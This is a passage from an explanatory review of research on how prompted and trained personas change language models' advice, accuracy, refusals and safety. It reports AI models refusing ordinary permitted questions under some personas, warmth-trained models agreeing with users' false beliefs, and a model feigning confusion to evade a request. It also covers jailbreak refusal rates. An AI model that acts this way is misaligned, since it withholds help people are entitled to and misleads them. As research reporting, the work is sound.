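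The base model used more approaches in its advice than the final model did, but barely matched them to the situation. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge, the base model's agreement with the human approach was 0.068 and the final model's was 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why imitating people failed

One way to restore variety is to train on human advice. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the final OLMo model on 6,610 situations. One was trained on the human reply alone, another on a short plan followed by the reply, and the third on a reconstructed line of reasoning followed by the reply. The effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people.

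The models learned the tone of a challenge better than its substance. When the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the models' imitations were Doomer. One man asked whether he was wrong to take fatty food away from his wife, whose gallbladder had been removed. The original model called his concern commendable. The model trained only on human replies told him he was wrong and needed to work on his attitude, but gave no reason.

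In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice each read six replies to four situations. They ranked the replies by what the person would want now and by what would help in the longer term. Each imitation model ranked above the original 23% to 25% of the time for what the person would want now, and 25% to 26% of the time for longer-term help. On seven-point scales, the imitations scored about 1.5 points lower for truthfulness and accountability, and more than a point higher for potential harm.

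These results don't show that people dislike varied advice, because the raters saw a small model's imitations of the human replies, not the replies themselves, and the training had damaged the model in other ways. A judging model found serious misunderstandings of the post in 31% to 42% of the imitations, against 4% or less of the original model's replies. The version trained only on human replies also lost 18 percentage points on a school mathematics test.

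The human replies were also an unreliable standard. Gemma identified 64 posts whose writers might have been at risk. By its ratings, the top human reply recognised the danger in 45% of these cases and the original model's reply did so in 77%. Gemma rated 19% of the human replies as potentially harmful, compared with 3% of the model's.

### Learning the approach before the quality

Kumar and colleagues then tried to keep the human choice of approach without the human wording. The most successful of their 13 training recipes works as follows:

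1. GPT-5.4 reads a post and its human reply, and reconstructs what an adviser might have noticed in the post.
2. The original OLMo model writes three replies with this reading in front of it and three without.
3. Gemma selects the reply whose approach is closest to the human one, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write such replies from the post alone.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight new replies to each post and Gemma rates them without seeing the human reply.

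The reward in the last step combines five ratings from 1 to 7:

reward = [ tone + understanding + truthfulness + (8 − harm) + (8 − wordiness) ] / 5

The next table shows how often each model made disagreement central to its reply without showing contempt. It separates situations where Gemma considered such disagreement central to good advice from those where Gemma considered it unnecessary. Gemma and Qwen both judged the replies, and the table gives the average of their results.

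| Model | Pushback when needed | Pushback when unnecessary | Change in truthfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5% | 2.0% | – |
| Imitation of human replies | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 |
| Approach only (steps 1–3) | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 |
| Quality only (step 4) | 28.6% | 2.8% | +0.64 |
| Approach, then quality | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 |

The model trained with the combined recipe challenged people almost as often as the imitation model when they needed to be challenged, and about half as often when they didn't. This doesn't prove that the order of training matters, because no recipe taught quality before approach, and the combined model also had more training than a model trained on either part alone.

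Another 159 people compared four of the models. They ranked the combined model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for what the person would want now. They also rated its advice 0.21 points higher for likely harm, whereas the judging models had predicted a fall of 0.36. The combined model may have learned things that people don't value because it was trained to score well with an automated judge, or a firm challenge may look riskier to human readers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Both differences are small, and the researchers didn't specify these comparisons in advance.

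The original model seems to have already had much of the information it needed. A linear probe on its activations from before it began to reply identified 75% of the situations where the human reply had been a challenge, yet the model's own replies were Stoic in only 5% of them. The failure therefore looks more like a matter of disposition than of ability. But much of the signal was in the wording of the posts, and detecting information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

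### Whether varied advice is worth having

If people rate models that reassure by default above more varied ones, developers might reasonably keep that default. Variety is not valuable in itself here either, since a model that picked its approach at random would be as likely to scold someone in a crisis as someone making excuses.

The case for more than one approach is that different situations call for different replies. By Gemma's labels, pushback is central to good advice in 642 of the 1,652 situations (39%), and the original model gave it in only about one in seven of those. A single default approach can do best on average and still fail in these situations. But the labels are open to dispute. Gemma labeled pushback unnecessary for a man who had insulted a friend and wanted to know if he was wrong, while Qwen labeled it central.

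The ratings also come from bystanders, who predicted what would help a stranger. Nobody followed up with the people who wrote the posts. A person in distress may value comfort more than an observer does, or may later appreciate a challenge that an observer found harsh.

Assistants may also expose people to fewer viewpoints, a harm that ratings of single replies can't detect. Someone who posts on Reddit can read dozens of comments, and one of them may raise an objection that the top comment left out. An assistant gives one reply, and the three assistants in this comparison all default to a supportive one. If that answer is wrong for the person asking, a second assistant will probably give another supportive answer.

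Users may get more criticism from such a model if they ask for it specifically, but they would have to know already that they needed it. In situations that called for pushback, the original OLMo model pushed back 13.5% of the time. Telling it which approach the human adviser had taken raised the rate to 23.6%, while a general instruction to work out whether the person needed comfort, accountability or something else left it at 13.2%.

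## Reasoning tests taken under a prompted persona

The quality of advice is partly a matter of opinion, so those results can't settle whether a persona makes a model worse at reasoning. Exam questions make the comparison easier because they have correct answers. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without a persona prompt and compare the scores. As in Yao's experiment, the prompt adds a persona to the assistant persona, and unlike fine-tuning, it has no lasting effect.

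### Nineteen people take the same exams

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 19 personas to four models and tested them on 24 sets of questions. The personas included "a physically-disabled person", "a Jewish person" and "a lifelong Republican". Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, and two other sets covered sport and short programming tasks. The researchers worded the persona instruction in three ways, ran each version three times and averaged the nine scores. Their baseline was the persona "Human", with which the models scored about as well as they did with no persona.

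The researchers mainly tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. With 80% of the personas, it scored significantly below the baseline on at least one set of questions. Scores fell most with the physically disabled and religious personas, by more than 35% on average in relative terms (a fall from 60% correct to 39% is a 35% loss). The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant loss overall. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

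A November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 showed bias with all the personas tested, Llama 2 with 80% of them and GPT-4-Turbo with 42%. The GPT-4-Turbo figure is hard to interpret because a significant drop on just one of the 24 sets was enough to count as bias. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, about 45% of unaffected personas would meet that standard. The actual test may have been stricter. Chance also can't explain the main model's results with the physically disabled persona, which scored significantly differently from an able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 sets.

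### Declining to answer and answering wrongly

A persona can lower a model's score by making it decline to answer or by making it get more questions wrong when it tries. ChatGPT-3.5 often declined. When prompted to act as a religious person, it said it lacked the expertise for a physics question, and as a Trump supporter, it said it wasn't well versed in transition metals. Such abstentions count as errors, and they made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for personas based on politics, race or gender.

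The two causes combine in a simple way:

share correct = share attempted × accuracy on the attempted questions

Suppose the "Human" persona gets 60 of 100 questions right. A 35% loss leaves the physically disabled persona with 39 right and 61 wrong. If 58% of those 61 are abstentions, the model declined about 35 questions and attempted 65. Its 39 correct answers are 60% of the questions it attempted, the same rate as the "Human" persona. On these assumed numbers, abstentions would account for the whole loss.

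Equal rates don't rule out worse reasoning, though. If the model declined mostly hard questions, it should have scored above 60% on the easier ones that remained. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared pairs of personas on only the questions that the model attempted under both. The gap between the able-bodied and physically disabled personas shrank, as the calculation suggests. But the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona on college mathematics. That figure comes from one subject and a single run with one wording, so its size is uncertain. Wrong answers are more worrying than abstentions, because a user can see an abstention and rephrase the question but gets no warning of a mistake.

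Debiasing instructions had little or no effect. The researchers told the model either not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. The last instruction widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding relevant expertise worked much better, for example by making the persona a physically disabled historian for history questions. This is practical only when the user knows in advance what the questions will be about.

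### Later models and irrelevant details

Those four models are several generations old. Later tests use different personas and questions, so they extend the results but don't replicate them.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested 162 personas on seven models, with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Any change of wording can change a model's score, so a persona matters only if it changes the score more than a paraphrase does. With most of the paraphrases, models scored about the same as with no persona, while scores varied much more across the personas. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst persona was 20.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 4.6 for GPT-4.

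Refusal rates varied with the wording of the persona, even between terms for the same group, and accurate portrayal can't justify these differences. Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused three times as often for a "homosexual person" as for a "gay person".

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, using personas with details that should make no difference. Some personas had only a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, and others only a favourite colour. These details could reduce a score by almost 30 percentage points. They changed scores significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, often for the worse. Larger models weren't significantly more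 robust.

Those figures exaggerate the problem because they use the worst of 12 names or six colours, and the lowest of several scores will be below the average even if the differences are random. However, in a regression on the personas' scores, names and colours lowered performance on average. So a persona can cause extra errors in models from 2024, although these results don't show whether the same is true of the frontier models of 2026.

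### Whether expert personas help

Many people begin a prompt with "You are an expert in", hoping for better answers. In an early test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) asked models from four families 2,410 factual questions. Putting a persona in the system prompt did not improve performance compared with no persona.

Luz de Araujo and Roth found some gains in an expert persona's own subject, which averages across subjects can hide. They ranked 193 conditions on MMLU: 162 personas, 30 paraphrases and one condition with no persona. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, 20th on social science as a whole and 56th on the full test. But the advantage was unreliable. On health questions, the no-persona condition ranked first, and the health professional personas had an average rank of about 59.

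In *Principled Personas*, expert prompts improved the score or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With a moderately specialised expert persona, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with a highly specialised expert persona and improved on half as many.

The average gains came from personas that another language model wrote to suit each question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". A fixed label such as "expert in math" produced no significant average gain. A label written for one question gives a hint about how to solve it, and that hint may have helped more than the persona. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same words as a topic heading, without mentioning an expert.

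Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drop in accuracy. They wrote 12 personas at different lengths and tested them on six models. Expert personas lowered MMLU scores, while a "Safety Monitor" persona made models refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Measurement | No persona | Shortest prompt | Longest prompt |
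|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 71.6% | 68.0% | 66.3% |
| Jailbreak attempts refused | 53.2% | 62.1% | 70.9% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt strengthens behaviour learned in post-training, such as tone, layout and refusal, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. In the table, longer prompts had more of both effects, which fits this explanation. Results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model grades out of 10, fit it less well. Expert personas matched to the task raised the score for reasoning by 0.40 but lowered it for mathematics by 0.10 and for coding by 0.65, although all three require logic. The grader may also give higher scores to answers that look expert. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona added no facts, only a structure that suited the grader better.

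Two of their models had extra training on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek's R1. Every persona, whatever its expertise, raised these two models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. The researchers think the longer prompt itself led to more careful reasoning. An equally long prompt without a persona would test that. The same two models refused none of the harmful requests, even as the Safety Monitor, apparently because the extra training had erased their earlier safety training and a persona prompt could not restore it.

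The experts in *Principled Personas* had one-line descriptions, which may be why they harmed performance less than those of Hu and colleagues. Length can't be the whole explanation, because even Hu and colleagues' shortest prompts lowered MMLU scores by 3.6 points. For a factual question, then, an expert persona could help or hurt, probably only slightly either way. There is more reason to use one when the user wants a particular format or tone.

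### Better labels with worse reasons

A model can also give a better answer under a persona without reasoning better. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and to pick out the words that justified each label. The models did this under 21 single-trait personas, such as Muslim, right-wing or 15 years old, and the researchers compared the labels and the chosen words with those of human annotators.

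Mistral-Medium labelled the posts more accurately under most personas, Qwen3-32B less accurately under all of them, and GPT-OSS-120B with about the same accuracy. But the words Mistral gave as its reasons matched the annotators' choices less closely under almost every persona, as did Qwen's. This test measures whether the stated reasons look right to people, but it doesn't show which words the model relied on.

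With or without a persona, all three models rated posts as more hateful than people did. They exaggerated less under the personas that produced the most accurate labels, including the right-wing and atheist ones. This probably explains why the labels improved, since a persona that lowers a model's hatefulness ratings will make its labels more accurate even if the model understands the posts no better.

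### A persona for the agent that decides

A persona can also shift a model's threshold for making a decision that has no known correct answer. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven language-model agents, each with its own role, discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. One agent chaired the meeting and decided whether to operate now, order more tests or do something else.

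The researchers generated the reports on each patient once, replayed them word for word in every run, and changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant. One version of each persona gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections. Another described only character traits, such as self-esteem that depends on being right.

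| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now (rules) | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Operate now (traits only) | – | 40% | 77.5% | 15% |
| All three runs of a case agree (rules) | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (rules) | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were much more consistent between runs than the chair with no persona. Judged by that consistency, either would seem more reliable, although the two reached nearly opposite decisions from the same evidence. In Bai and colleagues' terms, the personas reduced noise (scatter between runs) and added bias (a shift in one direction).

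The reduction in noise is mostly a result of the bias. If *pᵢ* is the share of runs that end in ruling *i*, and each run picks its ruling at random with those shares, then

*P*(three runs agree) = Σ *pᵢ*³

The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 runs and ordered more tests in the other four. All three runs agreed in 85% of cases, compared with the (56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 81% expected by chance. With no persona, all three agreed in 50% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 with no persona, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one.

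Bias here means a difference from the rulings of the chair with no persona, not a medical error, because the study had no reference standard for the right decision. The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery, which remained the plan in 88% of the avoidant chair's rulings and all of the other chairs' rulings. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the study measured the combined effect of both prompts.

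A consistent decision can still leave out relevant evidence. In one case, a 75-year-old man had compression in his neck and signs of excess fluid in the brain, either of which might have affected his walking. With no persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking got worse over the following year, and he then needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

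### Motivated reasoning

None of these experiments directly tests whether a persona biases how a model judges evidence. A Trump supporter has no political stake in a college mathematics problem, so the persona's lower score in *Bias Runs Deep* looks more like the effect of a stereotype about ability than of biased judgment.

The autocratic chair comes closer, because its traits describe a motivated reasoner. The prompt described it as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view, and as noticing supporting evidence more readily. The chair decided to operate sooner, but it overlooked about the same share of the warning signs in the case reports as the chair with no persona (50.1% against 50.0%). Under the rules of conduct, it overlooked 72%. The trait version overlooked more of the signs that mattered most to the decision than the chair with no persona, by 15 percentage points,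 but the difference came from only three cases.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, used ten assistant models with no added persona to rerun four studies of political opinion. In one study, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned which party supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same texts and measured whether the models' stated opinions rose and fell across the conditions as people's had.

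The models' answers mostly did not match those in the human studies. Models often gave no opinion, so only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a human study had enough answers. Three of the 22 showed a significant positive correlation, and none was strong. GPT-4o mini matched people moderately well on the energy law (a correlation of 0.53) but not on oil drilling and immigration (−0.26).

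This result is not surprising, because an assistant has no party to justify. It is still a useful baseline, because any motivated reasoning that appears after researchers add a political persona probably comes from the persona. Pate and colleagues report that two studies found personas biased models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025) gave models traits such as political affiliation and gender, and Cho and colleagues (2025) gave them occupations and goals.

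A direct test would give the keen cyclist described earlier one flawed traffic study in two versions that differ only in their conclusion. If *R* is the model's rating of the study's quality, the effect of the persona is

*M* = [ *R*(cyclist, favours car-free streets) − *R*(cyclist, opposes them) ] − [ *R*(no persona, favours) − *R*(no persona, opposes) ]

The second bracket removes any preference the assistant already had. If the cyclist rated the two versions 6 and 3 out of 7 while the assistant rated both 4, *M* would be 3. A persona that lowered every rating equally would have an *M* of 0, because harsher ratings alone don't indicate motivated reasoning.

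Some evidence of partiality comes from BBQ, a test of social bias that Luz de Araujo and Roth also used. Some of its questions ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". Personas chose someone from their own group more often than other personas chose someone from that group. The gay persona ranked 17th for accuracy overall but 191st on questions about gay people. This might be a form of identification with the group, or the model may just be repeating a word from its prompt. The answers often contradicted the stereotype about the group, so they made the model less biased as well as less accurate.

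### Acting and impairment

One of the three instructions in *Bias Runs Deep* was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that then gets a question wrong may be following that instruction, as with the medieval physician. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 scored poorly on questions about common misconceptions when it was given the persona of a person with a fascist ideology.

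Faithful role-play doesn't justify the physically disabled persona's wrong answers, since a physical disability is no reason to get history questions wrong. Few people could pass exams in college chemistry, law and programming, so a faithful portrayal would also have lowered the "Human" persona's score, yet the model scored as well with that persona as with none. Because the model limited the abilities of only some groups, the result is a stereotype even if the model was role-playing.

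Researchers have several ways to tell whether a model does worse under a persona because it is playing the part or because the persona impairs its reasoning. The cleanest is to add a detail that is irrelevant to the task. *Principled Personas* reports losses from adding names and favourite colours, which have no bearing on a person's ability to do algebra, so those losses can't be accurate role-play.

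The opposite approach uses a trait that ought to matter and checks whether scores change in the right order. Luz de Araujo and colleagues described people at six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate, and measured fidelity with Kendall's τ:

*τ* = (pairs of personas in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

*τ* is 1 if every better-educated persona scores higher and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. The largest Llama and Gemma models put the levels in roughly the right order on 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear order. But *τ* doesn't measure the size of the differences, which were small. Each level added an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from the bottom to the top. Real people with such different schooling would surely differ by far more on university-level questions, so the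 models only slightly imitated a lack of education. An irrelevant detail could sometimes lower their scores by much more.

Bai and colleagues' two versions of each persona, one with explicit rules and one with traits alone, separate obeying an instruction from taking on a character. An autocratic chair that decides quickly because its prompt tells it to is following orders. Traits alone kept 57% of the autocratic chair's effect on the choice to operate now and 76% of the avoidant chair's, so much of the shift did not depend on explicit orders. The rules did change how often the autocratic chair included a backup plan, from always with traits alone to only 40% of the time. The separation is imperfect because describing someone as drawn to avoiding what they fear comes close to telling them to delay.

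Another design keeps the persona and changes the instruction. If a model errs when told to answer as the schoolteacher would, but answers correctly when told to use her voice and get the facts right, it was imitating mistakes she would make. If it errs both times, either the persona has impaired its reasoning or it can't follow the second instruction. Gupta and colleagues' debiasing prompts failed on ChatGPT-3.5, which suggests that one of these two explanations applies to that model.

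Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried something similar, and larger and newer models did better. They either told models that irrelevant traits should not affect the quality of an answer, or had them answer without a persona and then revise in character. Both methods made models with at least 70 billion parameters less sensitive to irrelevant traits such as names and colours, but on average reduced the accuracy of smaller models. Answering first without a persona also made models portray differences in knowledge less faithfully, probably because they stayed close to their first answer. This method therefore suits a user who wants a correct answer in a particular voice, but not one who wants to see the mistakes a person with little schooling would make.

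## Accuracy after a character is trained into a model

Unlike a persona prompt, persona tuning affects every conversation, so any loss of accuracy affects even users who never asked for a character. Two studies seem to disagree about whether accuracy suffers. Maiya and colleagues report that their training method has little or no effect on general ability, while Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that friendlier models make more mistakes.

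### Eleven characters, three of them tested

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into each of three open assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The final stage of training for each character used 10,000 of the model's reflections on itself and 2,000 of its conversations with itself.

When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, a classifier still recognised the trained characters more reliably, on average, than characters set by a prompt. So if the training had few side effects, that wasn't because it was weak.

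They tested general ability with five multiple-choice benchmarks, but for only three of the characters. The "flourishing" character tells hard truths and puts humanity's well-being first. The "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that sounds helpful. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on four of the benchmarks. (WinoGrande tests common sense, and ARC Challenge tests school science.)

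| Model | Character | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama | Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama | Misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen | Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen | Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen | Misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
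| Gemma | Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma | Misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The researchers say the only notable losses in accuracy came from the misaligned character. They point out that its description includes giving plausible advice that misleads people, so training may have taught the model to give wrong answers. Qwen's results fit this explanation. Its MMLU score barely changed while its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points, so the model apparently kept its knowledge but came to favour falsehoods.

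However, Qwen also lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with the other two characters. That loss is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. "Little or no effect" understates it. Qwen lost almost as much with the candid character as with the gentle one, which suggests that the shared training process contributed more to the loss than kindness did. Qwen's gain of more than 10 points on WinoGrande also suggests that training changed how the model handles the test format. The researchers didn't train a neutral character for comparison, so they can't separate the effects of the process from those of the character.

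### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal wording and validation, while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the new replies to make warm versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

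The researchers measured warmth by how much more likely a reply is to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said", and confirmed the result with human ratings. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point.

The models wrote free-text answers to questions from four sets, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task.

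| Question set | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

After controlling for differences between tasks and models, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 points. The 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract is higher than any of these averages, so it must refer to particular models or conditions. Refusals didn't count as errors, so the extra errors were wrong answers.

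### Sadness and false beliefs

In further tests, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. They also tested each version with a false belief added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

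| Added to the question | Errors by warm models, compared with the originals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.4 points |
| High or low stakes | +7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | +6.6 |
| Any emotion | +8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | +11.9 |
| Admiration or deference | +5.2 |
| A false belief | +11.0 |
| An emotion and a false belief | +12.1 |

Of the personal details, sadness widened the gap most. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so emotion alone doesn't explain why the warm models did worse with sad users. Admiration narrowed the gap, which is surprising if warmth makes a model eager to please.

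The 11 points for false beliefs are not all sycophancy, because the warm models made more errors even when nobody suggested an answer. If *E* is the error rate, the extra sycophancy is

*S* = [ *E*(warm, belief) − *E*(warm, no belief) ] − [ *E*(original, belief) − *E*(original, no belief) ]

This is the gap between the models with a false belief (about 11 points) minus the gap without one (about 7 points), or roughly 4 points. Warmth training therefore made the models more sycophantic, but more than half of the 11-point gap is present even without a false belief.

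### The comparison with coldness

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' extra errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tend to contain more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

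The most informative check was to train Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' rates to 13 below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' rates in 79% of the conditions.

The researchers used identical settings to train the warm and cold versions of Qwen and the larger Llama model. They had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because training was unstable, so that version may have changed less for reasons unrelated to tone. They did not train cold versions of the two smaller models, Llama 8B and Mistral Small.

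Telling the original models to be warm in the system prompt had a similar effect, though it was weaker and less consistent.

### Training with no change of tone

A cold rewrite also changes the tone, and if a terse style makes a model more accurate, that gain could hide damage from the fine-tuning itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on the original replies as well as on warm ones (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*). They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, making it about ten times as large, and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

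| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and more on arithmetic. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training on long chats and testing on single questions. For small models, a drop in accuracy after warmth training is therefore weak evidence that warmth does harm, unless the experiment also trains a model on the original replies for comparison.

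The later study's result doesn't explain the errors of the larger warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues used far less data, and cold training on it did little harm to Qwen 32B or Llama 70B. The two named 8B models in the later study are closer to Llama 8B, the only model in the earlier study whose general knowledge suffered. The later study also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which don't show how a warm model words its answer. The best way to settle the dispute would be to train the larger models on the original replies and test them on the earlier study's written questions.

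A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth itself can reduce accuracy. They took 4,803 prompts from the same kinds of task as the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was always warm. The other was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. After training on either set, losses on arithmetic, logic and TruthfulQA never exceeded 4 points.

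But the two sets differed on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The average score fell from 50% to 35% with replies that were always warm, and rose from 50% to 52% with replies that varied in tone. The varied set also taught firmness, so some of the 17-point gap may come from firmness helping rather than warmth hurting. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that tone hardly matters.

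### Whether the two results conflict

The persona and warmth studies mostly agree on similar tests. The loving character's MMLU scores stayed within the margin of error, and four of the five warm models kept theirs. The results differ more on TruthfulQA, which the studies used in different forms. Maiya and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to ready-made answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write their own answers, in which a warm character can reassure the user, agree or soften a correction.

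Standard multiple-choice tests can therefore miss errors caused by a character. The warm models also made more errors on plain questions with no emotion or opinion attached, so the problem isn't limited to personal conversations. Requiring a written answer doesn't always reveal the errors either. The warm models' scores held up on GSM8K, which requires written solutions. Arithmetic problems leave little room for an answer that is kinder than the truth, but there is more room in the medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded to be about, for instance, a sick brother.

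A direct comparison would take little work, because Maiya and colleagues released all their models. Researchers could test the loving versions on the written questions, with and without a sad user. They could also test the sycophantic character, one of the eight characters missing from the benchmark table.

### Warm replies to difficult users

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the choice of warm training data affects safety. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary warmth training, which used the same rewriting method as the earlier study, made jailbreaks succeed more often in two of them.

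They then rewrote both sides of the conversations, making the users sceptical and blunt and the assistant's replies warm and calming. After training on these conversations, all four models resisted jailbreaks better than the originals and still sounded warmer, though their MMLU scores fell modestly. When the researchers rewrote only the users' side, safety improved but warmth didn't.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In the paper's example of a warm refusal, a user asks for torture methods, and the model claims not to understand and offers to help once the user explains. This is closer to evasion than to a firm refusal. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the same data would prevent factual errors.

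### Traits with adjustable strength

Most persona tuning produces one fixed character. *Persona Cartography* (2026) makes characters adjustable by training adapters, small sets of weight changes that can be stored separately and added to a model. It uses a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' recipe on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each adapter raises or lowers one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism.

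If *W*₀ is the original set of weights and Δ*Wᵢ* is the adapter for trait *i*, the combined model has the weights

*W* = *W*₀ + Σ *sᵢ* Δ*Wᵢ*

The scale *sᵢ* sets the strength of the trait. At 1 the adapter has its full effect, at 0 it has none, and at −1 it pushes the model in the opposite direction. The trait mostly rose or fell steadily with the scale, and the effects of several adapters were roughly additive.

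At moderate adapter scales, the models kept their benchmark scores. When the researchers combined five adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU scores became much more likely to drop once the adapters' scales added up to more than about 2. Larger models could be changed more strongly before their scores dropped. Finding no loss with a mild version of a character is therefore weak evidence that an extreme version would cause none.

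The adapters also changed unwanted behaviour:

- Lowering neuroticism made Gemma 3 27B less prone to expressions of frustration when it faced impossible problems.
- Raising agreeableness made Llama 8B resist more jailbreaks, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well removed most of this side effect.
- Changing agreeableness affected sycophancy, including how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly objected to its answer.

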